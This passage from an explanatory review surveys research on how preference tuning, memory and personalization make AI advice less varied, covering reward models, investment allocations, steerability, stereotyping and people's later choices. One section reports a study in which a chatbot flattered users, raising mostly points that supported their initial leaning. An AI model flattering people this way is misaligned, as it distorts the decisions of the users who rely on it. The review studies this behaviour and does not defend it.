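| The Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

The Pell Grant reply has the highest average benefit but the lowest win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by win rate. Ranking by win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points based on their position on each ballot.

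The proof is fairly intuitive if raters compare every pair equally often. Fitting the model makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. An answer's predicted win rate against the same set of answers rises with its reward, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. In the example, the fitted rewards are about 0.97 for scholarships, 0 for saving and −0.97 for the Pell Grant. If all three replies were equally likely at the start, tuning with β = 0.1 would reduce the probability of the Pell Grant reply to about one in 270 million.

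The reward model ranks the Pell Grant last because its scores reflect how many people prefer each reply but not how much they would gain. Tuning then makes the Pell Grant nearly absent from the replies. A larger β would lessen this second effect but leave the ranking unchanged.

Unlimited comparisons wouldn't solve the first problem either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank replies correctly by average benefit. A student who would gain 20 from the Pell Grant reply makes the same choice as one who would gain only slightly more from it than from the alternatives. Asking raters to score each reply's benefit could supply the missing information, but then a few people with extreme preferences could have a large influence.

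The problem arises when some answers matter far more to certain people than other answers do, as rare but valid options often do. If raters disagree only through random variation of the same kind for every answer, win rates generally rank the answers in the same order as their average benefits.

Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. The options had values between 0 and 1, and everyone agreed on those below 0.8. Each option above 0.8 was worth twice its stated value to half the people and nothing to the rest, so these options had the highest average values. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option with an average value of 0.9 equal to one worth 0.4 to everyone. A recommendation that would be ideal for half the users can therefore rank below one that everybody finds mediocre.

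Income is hidden only if the prompt leaves it out. If low-income students mention their finances when they ask, and other low-income students rate the replies, the reward model can learn that raters prefer the Pell Grant reply for those prompts. Preference tuning will then amplify that reply as strongly as it amplifies scholarships for other prompts. But if high-income raters also judge the replies, the result depends on how well they can imagine needing the money.

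## Does the advice change when the user's circumstances are unusual?

A narrow default does little harm if the model abandons it once the user gives a reason to. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. The vegan only has to send one extra message. The student who repairs engines at weekends would lose much more if the model still recommended computer science after she mentioned the engines.

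A sharpened default takes more evidence to overturn, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but we can't infer from that arithmetic how real models behave. In experiments, models respond to personal facts, but often mainly to one or two of them, and sometimes to facts that shouldn't matter.

### One fact that outweighs the rest

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested this on investment advice. They invented 1,000 clients, each with an age, income, savings, debts, a stated risk tolerance, a date when they would need the money, and several other characteristics. In real life, older people tend to have more savings, so it's hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to age or to savings. Ross and Lo avoided this problem with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads each characteristic evenly over its range and keeps the characteristics nearly uncorrelated. Four OpenAI models then divided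 each client's money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, bonds and index funds, and explained their choices.

For each type of investment, Ross and Lo fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the recommended percentage from the client's characteristics. Each characteristic has a weight s, its share of the total predictive importance. Their measure of concentration is Σ s², which equals 1 if a single characteristic has all the weight and 0.1 if ten characteristics share it equally. This measure is meaningful only when the fitted model predicts well. For GPT-4o's allocations to stocks and cash, the fitted models accounted for more than 80% of the variation.

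In GPT-4o's stock allocations, stated risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight, so everything else about the client hardly counted. The square of that share is 0.778, which accounts for nearly all of the allocations' concentration of 0.78. The table shows the weight of risk tolerance for all four models and how similar their portfolios were across clients.

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance, stocks | Weight of risk tolerance, bonds | Similarity across clients | Similarity with required web search |
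|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 74.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 57.6% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 38.9% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.9% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Ross and Lo put the weight of risk tolerance at 57% to 88%, which fits GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano but is too high for the other two models. They call the pattern heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many facts depends mostly on one or two. It differs from default collapse because clients receive different portfolios. But two people who describe themselves as aggressive investors would get a similar share of stocks from GPT-4o, even if one is 30 with large savings and the other is 70 with debts.

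Risk tolerance is supposed to affect advice, and Ross and Lo acknowledge that earlier researchers considered this kind of response broadly appropriate. They object that financial suitability standards also cover a client's capacity to bear losses, which depends on income, savings and when the client needs the money. People also misjudge their own risk tolerance, and tend to overstate it when markets are rising.

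A high concentration can be reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important fact for every model was whether the client had an education goal. This makes sense because the products included a college savings plan, which has little to offer most people without such a goal.

A circumstance can also have a low weight because it is rare, even when the adviser responds to it sensibly. Suppose an adviser recommends 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% in stocks to four equal groups of clients, depending on their risk tolerance, and subtracts 40 percentage points for the one client in fifty who urgently needs cash. The urgent need would account for only about 6% of the variation in the recommendations, although it is decisive for the clients who have it. Rarity can't excuse the models' neglect of the client's timeline, because Ross and Lo spread the clients across four timelines, and roughly a quarter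 of them were investing for five years or less.

### More facts, but more similar portfolios

GPT-5.4 took more of the client's characteristics into account than GPT-4o did, yet its portfolios were more alike. Ross and Lo measured the similarity of two portfolios by adding up the smaller of the two percentages for each product and dividing by the sum of the larger percentages. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36, which means that two clients would have roughly 53% of their money in the same products, compared with about 41% for GPT-4o.

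The two results are compatible. A model that puts one client in stocks and another in bonds based on a single answer will produce very different portfolios, while a model that weighs ten facts may make only small adjustments to a standard mix. Low similarity between portfolios therefore isn't evidence of good personal advice on its own.

Web search made the portfolios of all three GPT-5.4 models more alike. The overlap between two of GPT-5.4's clients rose to about 60%. The prompt required the models to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. These are the same for every client, so the searches probably gave the models the same reasons to choose the same products. Wright and colleagues found that web pages made factual claims more varied, so the effect of search may depend on what a model looks up. For GPT-4o, search left similarity unchanged but cut the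 weight of risk tolerance in cash allocations from 82.4% to 42.1%, while its weight in stock allocations fell only to 80.8%.

Two AI judges compared GPT-5.4's explanations to 100 clients, written with and without search. They judged that the reasoning suited the client better with search in 37% of comparisons and better without it in 3%, and the rest were ties. A client would therefore find the explanation at least as personal with search as without it, even though search made the portfolio more like everyone else's.

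### Training away the other side

Ross and Lo measured finished models, so their results don't show what made the advice inflexible. Dierking and colleagues produced inflexibility on purpose and watched it develop. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite sides of a cultural value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. The researchers trained each model separately toward each side of six such values, for twelve runs per model, and tested checkpoints on questions left out of training.

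At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the questions without guidance to find the model's default answers. They then told it to answer from one side's view and, separately, from the other's. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. Finally, they described each side and asked which answer matched it, to test whether the model could recognize the view.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1 after supervised fine-tuning and after a later repair. The default starts at 50% because the runs come in opposite pairs. Another AI model rated the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the requested side.

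| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognized both views | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Followed instructions in free text (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Steerability fell early in training. After 48 of more than 1,300 steps, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on only 27% of questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also became less steerable. Steerability fell even on questions about work and family, although the researchers had excluded both topics from training.

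A model can remain steerable even when its default has collapsed. When Dierking and colleagues used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every strength of the KL penalty. But the model still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions with a β of 2, compared with fewer than 25% with a β of 0.05. (The paper reports the inverse of β.) A developer who checked only the defaults would see two nearly identical models, even though one is much less likely to give the other answer when a user asks for it.

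They also simulated disagreement among raters in RLHF by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. With the weakest penalty and a quarter of the answers reversed, the final models chose the majority's side by default 93% of the time, compared with 92% when the raters were unanimous. The reward model had learned the majority's side and applied it to nearly every question. With 45% of the answers reversed, the final models still chose the majority's side 70% of the time. These training runs showed the amplification that the formula for preference tuning predicts.

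### Forgotten or unused?

When Llama-3.1 failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to identify the answer the instruction called for, which Dierking and colleagues call a "can't" failure. Less often, it could identify the right answer but didn't give it, which they call a "won't" failure.

The trained models may still be able to recognize both views. A model that guessed at random would do so on 25% of questions, but the trained models did so on only 11%. This suggests that they often picked the trained answer whatever the question was, which doesn't require them to have forgotten anything. Their free-text answers support this reading. When told to argue for the side that training opposed, the final models still scored 5.12 on average, down from 6.28. They leaned in the requested direction when writing freely but almost never chose the matching option from a pair.

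The repair also suggests that the collapsed models still had the knowledge. The researchers trained the collapsed Llama-3.1 models only on recognition questions, with no instructions to adopt a view. Within a few steps, recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the default mostly stayed the same. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks. The repair also harmed one of the twelve models, which gave usable free-text answers only 21% of the time.

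If the method works for advice, a developer could keep a sensible default and still restore the model's ability to recommend something else. The researchers propose a separate method, stance-distribution matching, for changing how often each view appears by default.

Real training is much less one-sided than this. Developers combine many goals, and few users face two ready-made options or say which value they want the model to follow. The student mentions engines, and the model has to work out what that implies. Dierking and colleagues also ran each setting only once. The fall from 88% to 0.9% shows what extreme training can do but is a poor estimate of what has happened to any commercial model.

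### What released models lose

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in released models by comparing base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with versions trained to follow instructions. In a typical task, the model saw several of one person's survey answers and had to predict the next one. This training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability that also supplied examples, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. So the trained models could still learn from examples but were worse at using them to adjust to a particular person.

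Many of the losses were small. When the models predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs, post-training lowered accuracy from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma, from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama and from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen.

The probabilities changed far more. Gemma's average loss on the same survey rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from 22% to less than 2%. Its best guess was right nearly as often as before, but it gave much less probability to the other answers. As with the squared shares earlier, someone with uncommon views would have to supply more evidence to change the model's answer. These were small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest assistants.

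### When personal data shortens the list

Many assistants now store facts about their users, so the student might not have to mention the engines twice. But stored facts can mislead a model. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The memory system retrieves the user's preference for music with a strong rhythm, so the model recommends fast tracks.

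Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how many useful suggestions a model drops when it is given a user's personal data. They combined 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 user profiles, which included age, gender, profession, health and finances. They pooled the suggestions from all the replies to each request, about 20 suggestions per request, and had an AI model judge which would be useful to each person. They then calculated the percentage of a person's useful suggestions that appeared in the reply.

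GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the suggestions that would be useful to a user when it had no personal data, and 34.2% when it had the user's profile. Adding retrieved conversations instead of a profile lowered the figure to 66.4%, and adding both lowered it to 35.1%. All 13 models that Wang and colleagues tested gave fewer useful suggestions when they had a profile.

Users may prefer a shorter list, since seven well-chosen suggestions can be better than 17 miscellaneous ones. People rated replies written without personal data 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness and replies written with a profile 4.5, so they barely noticed a loss. The ratings show that the remaining suggestions were good, but they are weak evidence about the missing ones, because readers can't easily notice when an option has been left out.

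Which suggestions disappear matters more than how many. Wang and colleagues examined this using a question about ways to earn extra income. The model steered people aged 22 or younger toward online surveys and small digital tasks, and women toward selling crafts. It suggested consulting less often to people in poor physical health, even though the instructions for judging usefulness gave consulting as an example of an option that is still reasonable for someone with a physical illness. The case study covered only 20 profiles and 42 possible suggestions, and with so many comparisons some differences would appear by chance. If the pattern holds up, the model could leave out a rare but valid option for the people it predicts are unlikely to take it.

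Asking the models to first consider whether the personal data was relevant helped only a little. With a profile and retrieved conversations, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 39.1 to 45.4, still far below the 86.5 it reached without the personal data.

### Summaries narrow more than conversations

The way a system stores personal data seems to matter. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 test cases from real conversations with chatbots. In each case, the user had expressed a preference in one setting and then asked an open question of the same kind in another. For example, someone who had preferred Python for one programming job might ask which language to use for a different one. Python would be one of several reasonable answers. The researchers drew ten answers to each question, grouped those that would be equally useful, and calculated the entropy of the groups.

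GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in the study, gave the equivalent of about 2.8 equally common answers per question without memory and 2.6 when it received the user's whole history. With mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant, the number fell to 1.6. Across six models and five memory systems, entropy, a measure of how varied the answers were, was 34.7% lower with a memory system than with the whole history. In about a third of cases with a memory system, all ten answers were effectively the same, compared with 6% when the model had no memory.

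A memory system probably narrows the answers because it puts a short statement of the user's preference next to the question. In a full history, the same preference is one remark among dozens of unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues found that the narrowing generally weakened as they added more unrelated conversations for the systems to process, though it never disappeared.

Some of this narrowing is welcome, because a Python programmer may well want Python again. Tan and colleagues accept that it's debatable whether a stored preference should apply to a particular question. They also chose questions that produced varied answers without memory, so the loss on ordinary questions could be smaller. The risk for personal advice is greatest when someone wants a change. If a chatbot remembers years of programming questions, a user who asks what else she could do for a living may hear mostly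 about other jobs in software.

### The person and the group average

A profile can also lead a model to treat someone as a typical member of a group. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that stating a fact such as age or gender can influence a system's recommendations, even though the user hasn't asked it to optimize for anything.

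*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Seven models predicted each respondent's answers to 55 questions, given either no information, a demographic profile or a conversation. The study then checked whether the predicted answers were closer to the average of the person's demographic group than the person's real answers were. With GPT-5.1, this was true for 80.8% of people when the model had a profile and 32.4% when it had a conversation, compared with about 50% when another group member's real answers replaced the model's.

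The first of these figures looks worse than it is. If a model knows only basic facts about someone, such as age, education and occupation, the group average is usually its best guess, and a perfect predictor with that information would score close to 100%. The model is like an adviser who knows nothing about a student and names the option that suits most students. Profiles made the predictions more accurate for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. The smaller Qwen model's result is harder to justify, because a profile moved its answers toward the group average for 69.4% of people and lowered its correlation from 0.599 to 0.550.

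Conversations moved GPT-5.1's answers away from the group average but no closer to the individual. Its correlation was 0.539 after a conversation about careers and 0.574 after one about investments, both lower than with no information at all. This isn't surprising, because AI models wrote the conversations from the demographic profiles, so the text contained little about what the real person valued.

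Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations. For three of the four models, the answers were clearly further from the group average with the conversations than with a profile. But this check measured only distance from the average, and random answers would also be far from it. In a preliminary experiment, they gave GPT-5.1 statements of values drawn from the survey in addition to the profile. The share of people whom the model pulled toward the average rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, perhaps because the statements were typical of the groups.

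Most people of the student's age with similar marks go to university, and only her remarks about engines and classrooms suggest that a different option might suit her. A more direct test would keep her age and marks the same, add or remove those remarks, and check whether the recommendation changed.

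## Do people's own choices become more alike?

Similar recommendations make people's choices more alike only if people follow them. Suppose that, on their own, 50% of students would choose computer science, 30% mechanical engineering, 15% economics and 5% an apprenticeship, and that a collapsed model recommends computer science to 97% of them and the apprenticeship to 0.1%. If a random fifth of the students follow the model's advice, the share choosing computer science rises to 59% and the share choosing the apprenticeship falls to 4%. If three quarters follow it, the shares are 85% and 1.3%.

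The higher figure is plausible. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, though they had no lasting gain in well-being over a control group. But "following" can mean booking a check-up as well as changing careers, and some people would have done the same thing anyway. People also seem to weigh the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

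### When explaining yourself takes effort

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, offer a reason why people might knowingly accept an answer that doesn't quite suit them. In their model, each user's preference is a single number θ, such as the political slant a journalist wants for an article. Preferences follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the AI starts from exactly this distribution. The user sends the AI a signal s, which equals θ plus noise with variance v, and the AI returns its best estimate:

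output = [σ²/(σ² + v)] s + [v/(σ² + v)] μ.

A user who explains nothing gets the population average, μ. A more precise signal brings the output closer to θ but takes effort, equal to λ × ½ ln(1 + σ²/v). Users either choose the precision that minimizes the expected squared error plus this effort, or do the task alone for a fixed amount of effort.

The table works this out for an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and λ = 1, when everyone uses the AI.

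| User's preference | What the user does | Average output | Expected squared error | Error plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | Explains | 1.07 | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| 3 | Explains at length | 2.56 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

The 61% of users within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average all accept the default. Moderately unusual users end up with the outputs furthest from what they wanted, because the default doesn't suit them but isn't bad enough to make explaining their preferences worthwhile. Very unusual users get a closer match, though they lose more overall once the effort of explaining is counted. If working alone takes little enough effort, the most unusual users don't use the AI at all.

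Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, and that more variety is lost when explaining one's preferences to the AI takes more effort. If the AI starts from too narrow a distribution, as a model that exaggerates the share of common answers does, nearly all the harm falls on people with uncommon preferences, because the others would have accepted the default anyway. The loss can compound if each generation of AI learns from the previous generation's outputs. In that case, if everyone uses the AI and all preferences lie within some fixed distance of the average, all outputs eventually become identical. People who continue to work without AI prevent this by adding variety back to the training data.

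This model fits some kinds of advice better than others. Savings advice can be given as a number, and a cautious saver may well accept a figure near the average rather than explain her caution. But there is no average of a computing degree and an apprenticeship, so the default career suggestion is more likely to be the most common one.

The model also assumes, too optimistically, that users know what they want and what the AI would suggest by default. A student who has never considered an apprenticeship doesn't know that she has anything to explain to the AI, so even a very unusual user might accept the default. However, the model is too pessimistic about the AI's benefits, because it treats every user's preference as correct, which means the AI can never improve a decision. Many of the people in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues would probably have gained from moving closer to standard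 financial advice.

### When everyone relies on the same source

Shared advice can do harm even when everyone wants the same thing. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each hire one person from the same candidate pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

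Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other does, even though both firms would do better if neither used it. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

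An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose only one of three candidates is any good. A firm's own evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, while the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The order of the other two is random. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
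|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate falls from 44% to 42.5%. With a shared ranking, both firms miss her whenever the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 15% of the time. Two independent evaluators both miss her only 12% of the time, because the second often picks her when the first does not.

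According to *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), firms that each choose the best source for themselves will together still get at least half the value that the best combination of sources would give them. Under that best combination, the firms would hire a particular group of candidates. If earlier firms have already hired candidates worth at least half of that group's total value, the bound holds. If not, more than half of the value is still available when the firms' turns come, and they could expect to get at least that much by switching sources. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing at least as well.

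The bound applies to any number of firms, as long as each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. It describes the worst case, though losing half would still be a lot. In the example, the firms do best when each uses a different source. They then find the good candidate 91% of the time, compared with 85% when both use the algorithm.

Both results assume that a candidate is worth the same to every firm and that only one firm can hire her. Some personal advice involves similar competition. If a chatbot tells everyone in a city about the same underpriced flat, most of them will miss out on it. But any number of people can read the same book or get divorced. The assumption of equal value fits personal advice even less well, because a rare but valid option is good for some people and bad for most. The reassuring bound also depends on equal value. For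 older matching models in which each firm values the candidates differently, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a worst-case loss that grows with the square root of the number of firms.

### From stories to decisions

The early experiments were about writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI ideas could make short stories more creative but also made them more similar to one another, and Castro and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He (2024) for related evidence. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas varied less across people. These results show that a model's suggestions can end up in what people write, but taking up a suggested career affects a person's life far more than using a suggested story idea.

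In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 American adults ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money between a savings account and a fund or deciding how much to give a stranger. Most of the tasks involved real money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

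The chatbot tended to flatter people, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported their initial leaning. Even so, the chats narrowed the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap shrank at least marginally significantly in ten tasks and grew in one. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected such chats to widen the gap. A version of the chatbot told to be more supportive narrowed it less, but didn't widen it.

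This is the best evidence so far that talking to AI makes decisions more alike, but it shows only that the average choices of two groups moved closer together. Suppose that, on average, people leaning toward the fund would have put 70% of their money in it and people leaning away would have put in 30%, and the chats changed these averages to 65% and 35%. The choices within each group could still have become more varied, or a few very unusual choices could have disappeared with little effect on either average.

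Some of the convergence was also an improvement. On tasks with a correct answer, the chats raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between these tasks and subjective ones. On subjective tasks, it's harder to judge whether people's choices improved as they became more alike.

### Three dilemmas and three chatbots

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise the people who had written three real Reddit posts. One poster had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third had signed a lease two hours away from a family that relied on his rent and his care for a sibling. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations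 to others.

Participants wrote advice on one dilemma at a time, in varying order, and filled in part of a values questionnaire after each. They had no AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

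After the chats, participants gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones. Compared with the readers, their scores rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power, while raw ratings of concern for others barely fell. All three chatbots moved people in a similar direction. By the third dilemma, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

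Participants also borrowed words from their chatbots. Rahman and colleagues compared each piece of advice with the chatbot's messages to its writer and with the same chatbot's messages to someone else about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher when the messages came from the writer's own chat. Few people copied whole phrases, and the longest shared sequence averaged fewer than two content words.

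Yet the researchers detected no convergence in the advice. Each chatbot's replies to different people were very similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the people's own messages. But after talking to a chatbot, people wrote advice that was no more alike than the readers' advice, after accounting for how similar each group's advice had been at the start. The dilemma explained 81% of the variation in a two-dimensional map of the texts, and the choice of chatbot or summary explained 0.6%.

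Pushing everyone in the same direction doesn't have to make them more alike. If everyone's score rises by 0.4, the differences between their scores stay the same. But when people choose between two options, a uniform push can make their choices more alike. If people's leanings on whether to take a job follow a bell curve and are evenly split, moving everyone half a standard deviation in the same direction would put 69% on one side.

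Rahman and colleagues can't tell whether people's choices became more alike, because they didn't record what each person recommended. They measured embedding distance, which could miss a change from "take the job" to "stay". All the readers of a given dilemma also saw the same AI-written text, so if AI text makes advice more alike in general, the comparison group may have shown the effect too. And with only 50 people per group, a modest change in variety would have been hard to detect.

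The values questionnaire provides mixed evidence of convergence. Relative to where each group started, the chat groups' value profiles pointed in slightly more varied directions than the readers' right after the chats. By the third dilemma, that difference had disappeared, but people in the chat groups varied less in how strongly they favored some values over others. Relative to the readers, this variation had fallen by 39% of its initial level, partly because the readers had become more varied overall. It is therefore hard to conclude that people adopted a common set of priorities.

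The participants were also advising strangers, and their chatbot wasn't allowed to recommend anything. Someone who asks what to do about her own marriage may get a direct recommendation and return to the conversation for weeks.

### Are models standardizing thought?

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion article, makes the broadest case for concern. It argues that billions of people using similar models may gradually come to write, see things and reason alike. It accepts that some standardization helps people coordinate, but warns that too much would reduce the variety of thought that helps groups solve problems.

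The evidence is strongest for language. When models polish posts, news articles and essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it becomes harder to infer an author's age, gender or personality from them. The article also cites an experiment in which people wrote with a model that researchers had slanted, and their opinions moved toward its slant. This shows that a slanted assistant can influence opinions, but not that ordinary assistants make people's opinions converge.

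The claim about lasting changes in thinking is a forecast. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has followed people long enough to see whether their reasoning changes or whether any change is reversible. Their 2025 preprint reports that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, but people who let a model edit their sentences don't necessarily let it make decisions such as which career to choose. The article also cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's result as a warning about shared algorithms, without mentioning that the result depends on firms competing for the same candidates.

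The experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Rahman and colleagues each lasted a single session, so they can't test this forecast. With repeated use, temporary shifts in values might become lasting, or people might learn to discount the AI's influence.

### What a field study would have to measure

A trial of career reflection by Soh and colleagues comes closest to a field study. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes how participants spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. The researchers ran the trial first with college students and then with a larger online sample, and followed up a month later. The AI groups ended the program less committed to their career plans, which might mean they had found better options or merely lost confidence in good plans. The main outcomes were questionnaire measures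 of career identity, which can't show whether participants went on to choose the same careers as one another.

A study of actual decisions would need to record what people were considering beforehand, what the AI recommended and what they then did, such as which course they enrolled in, where they put their savings or whether they moved out. It should compare the AI's advice with the advice people would otherwise get. If teachers already steer nearly every student with good marks toward university, a chatbot that does the same changes little, and one that occasionally mentions apprenticeships could make students' choices more varied.

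The researchers would then have to compare the spread of decisions between groups, with a measure such as the effective number of options, and count rare choices separately because they hardly affect such measures. Detecting a change in rare choices takes a large trial. If 5% of students choose an apprenticeship without AI and 3% with it, each group needs about 1,500 students for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a group of 50, as in the dilemma experiment, only two or three students would choose an apprenticeship even without AI.

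If fewer students chose apprenticeships, that wouldn't by itself show that the advice was worse. The study would also need facts recorded at the start, such as whether a student hates classrooms, to identify those an apprenticeship would probably suit. If the decline was among these students, and a year or two later they were more likely to have dropped out or to regret their choice, AI advice would have steered them away from a good option. If the decline was mostly among students an apprenticeship wouldn't have suited, the choices would be more alike and also better.

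Where course places are limited, researchers should assign whole schools to use AI or not. If only a few students in each school used it, they wouldn't all apply for the same courses, and the study would miss the kind of harm Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

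## What can users and designers do to bring rare options back?

Users can change what they ask, and designers can change how their software uses the model. Asking again and raising the temperature are the simplest fixes, but they recover few rare options. Asking for several options in one reply recovers more, and good clarifying questions can help show which one suits the user.

### Why asking again recovers little

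If a collapsed model recommends an apprenticeship in 0.1% of its replies, a student would have to ask roughly 693 times for an even chance of seeing it at least once. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that real models can be this repetitive. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and had it answer each opinion question 50 times as each person. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were the same.

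A higher temperature can't make up for such a large imbalance. If the model's internal scores for two answers differ by g, the leading answer is exp(g/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T. On some of the tasks that Jang and colleagues set, the gap exceeded 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2. At a temperature of 2, the second answer would still appear less than once in a thousand draws.

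High temperatures also make the answers worse. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, Gemma 2 9B, turned ambiguous requests into database queries. At high temperatures, it wrote queries that wouldn't run.

A user who wants a second answer will probably do somewhat better by rewording the question than by pressing "regenerate". When Jang and colleagues varied the phrasing and shuffled the answer options between calls to the model, the gap between its answers and real survey results shrank by 21%.

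### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy for typicality bias, needs only a different prompt:

1. The user or the software asks for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each.
2. The model writes all the answers and their probabilities in one reply.
3. If the task needs a single answer, the software draws one at random, using the stated probabilities as weights.
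4. If five aren't enough, the user asks for five more in the same conversation.

The idea is that a collapsed model still gives its most typical reply, but when the prompt asks for several answers with probabilities, that reply contains a range of answers. If someone asks for five coffee jokes with probabilities instead of one joke, the most typical reply is a set of different jokes rather than one particular joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a set can approximate the range the base model learned.

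The table shows their results for creative writing, averaged across models. The score is embedding distance as a percentage, the same measure used earlier for Olmo 3. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities | Share of the gain from the list alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
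| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 89% |

Verbalized Sampling produced writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time did, but most of that gain came from asking for a list. People who rated pairs of texts also found its output the most varied, though for jokes its lead over the plain list was small (3.01 against 2.93 on a four-point scale).

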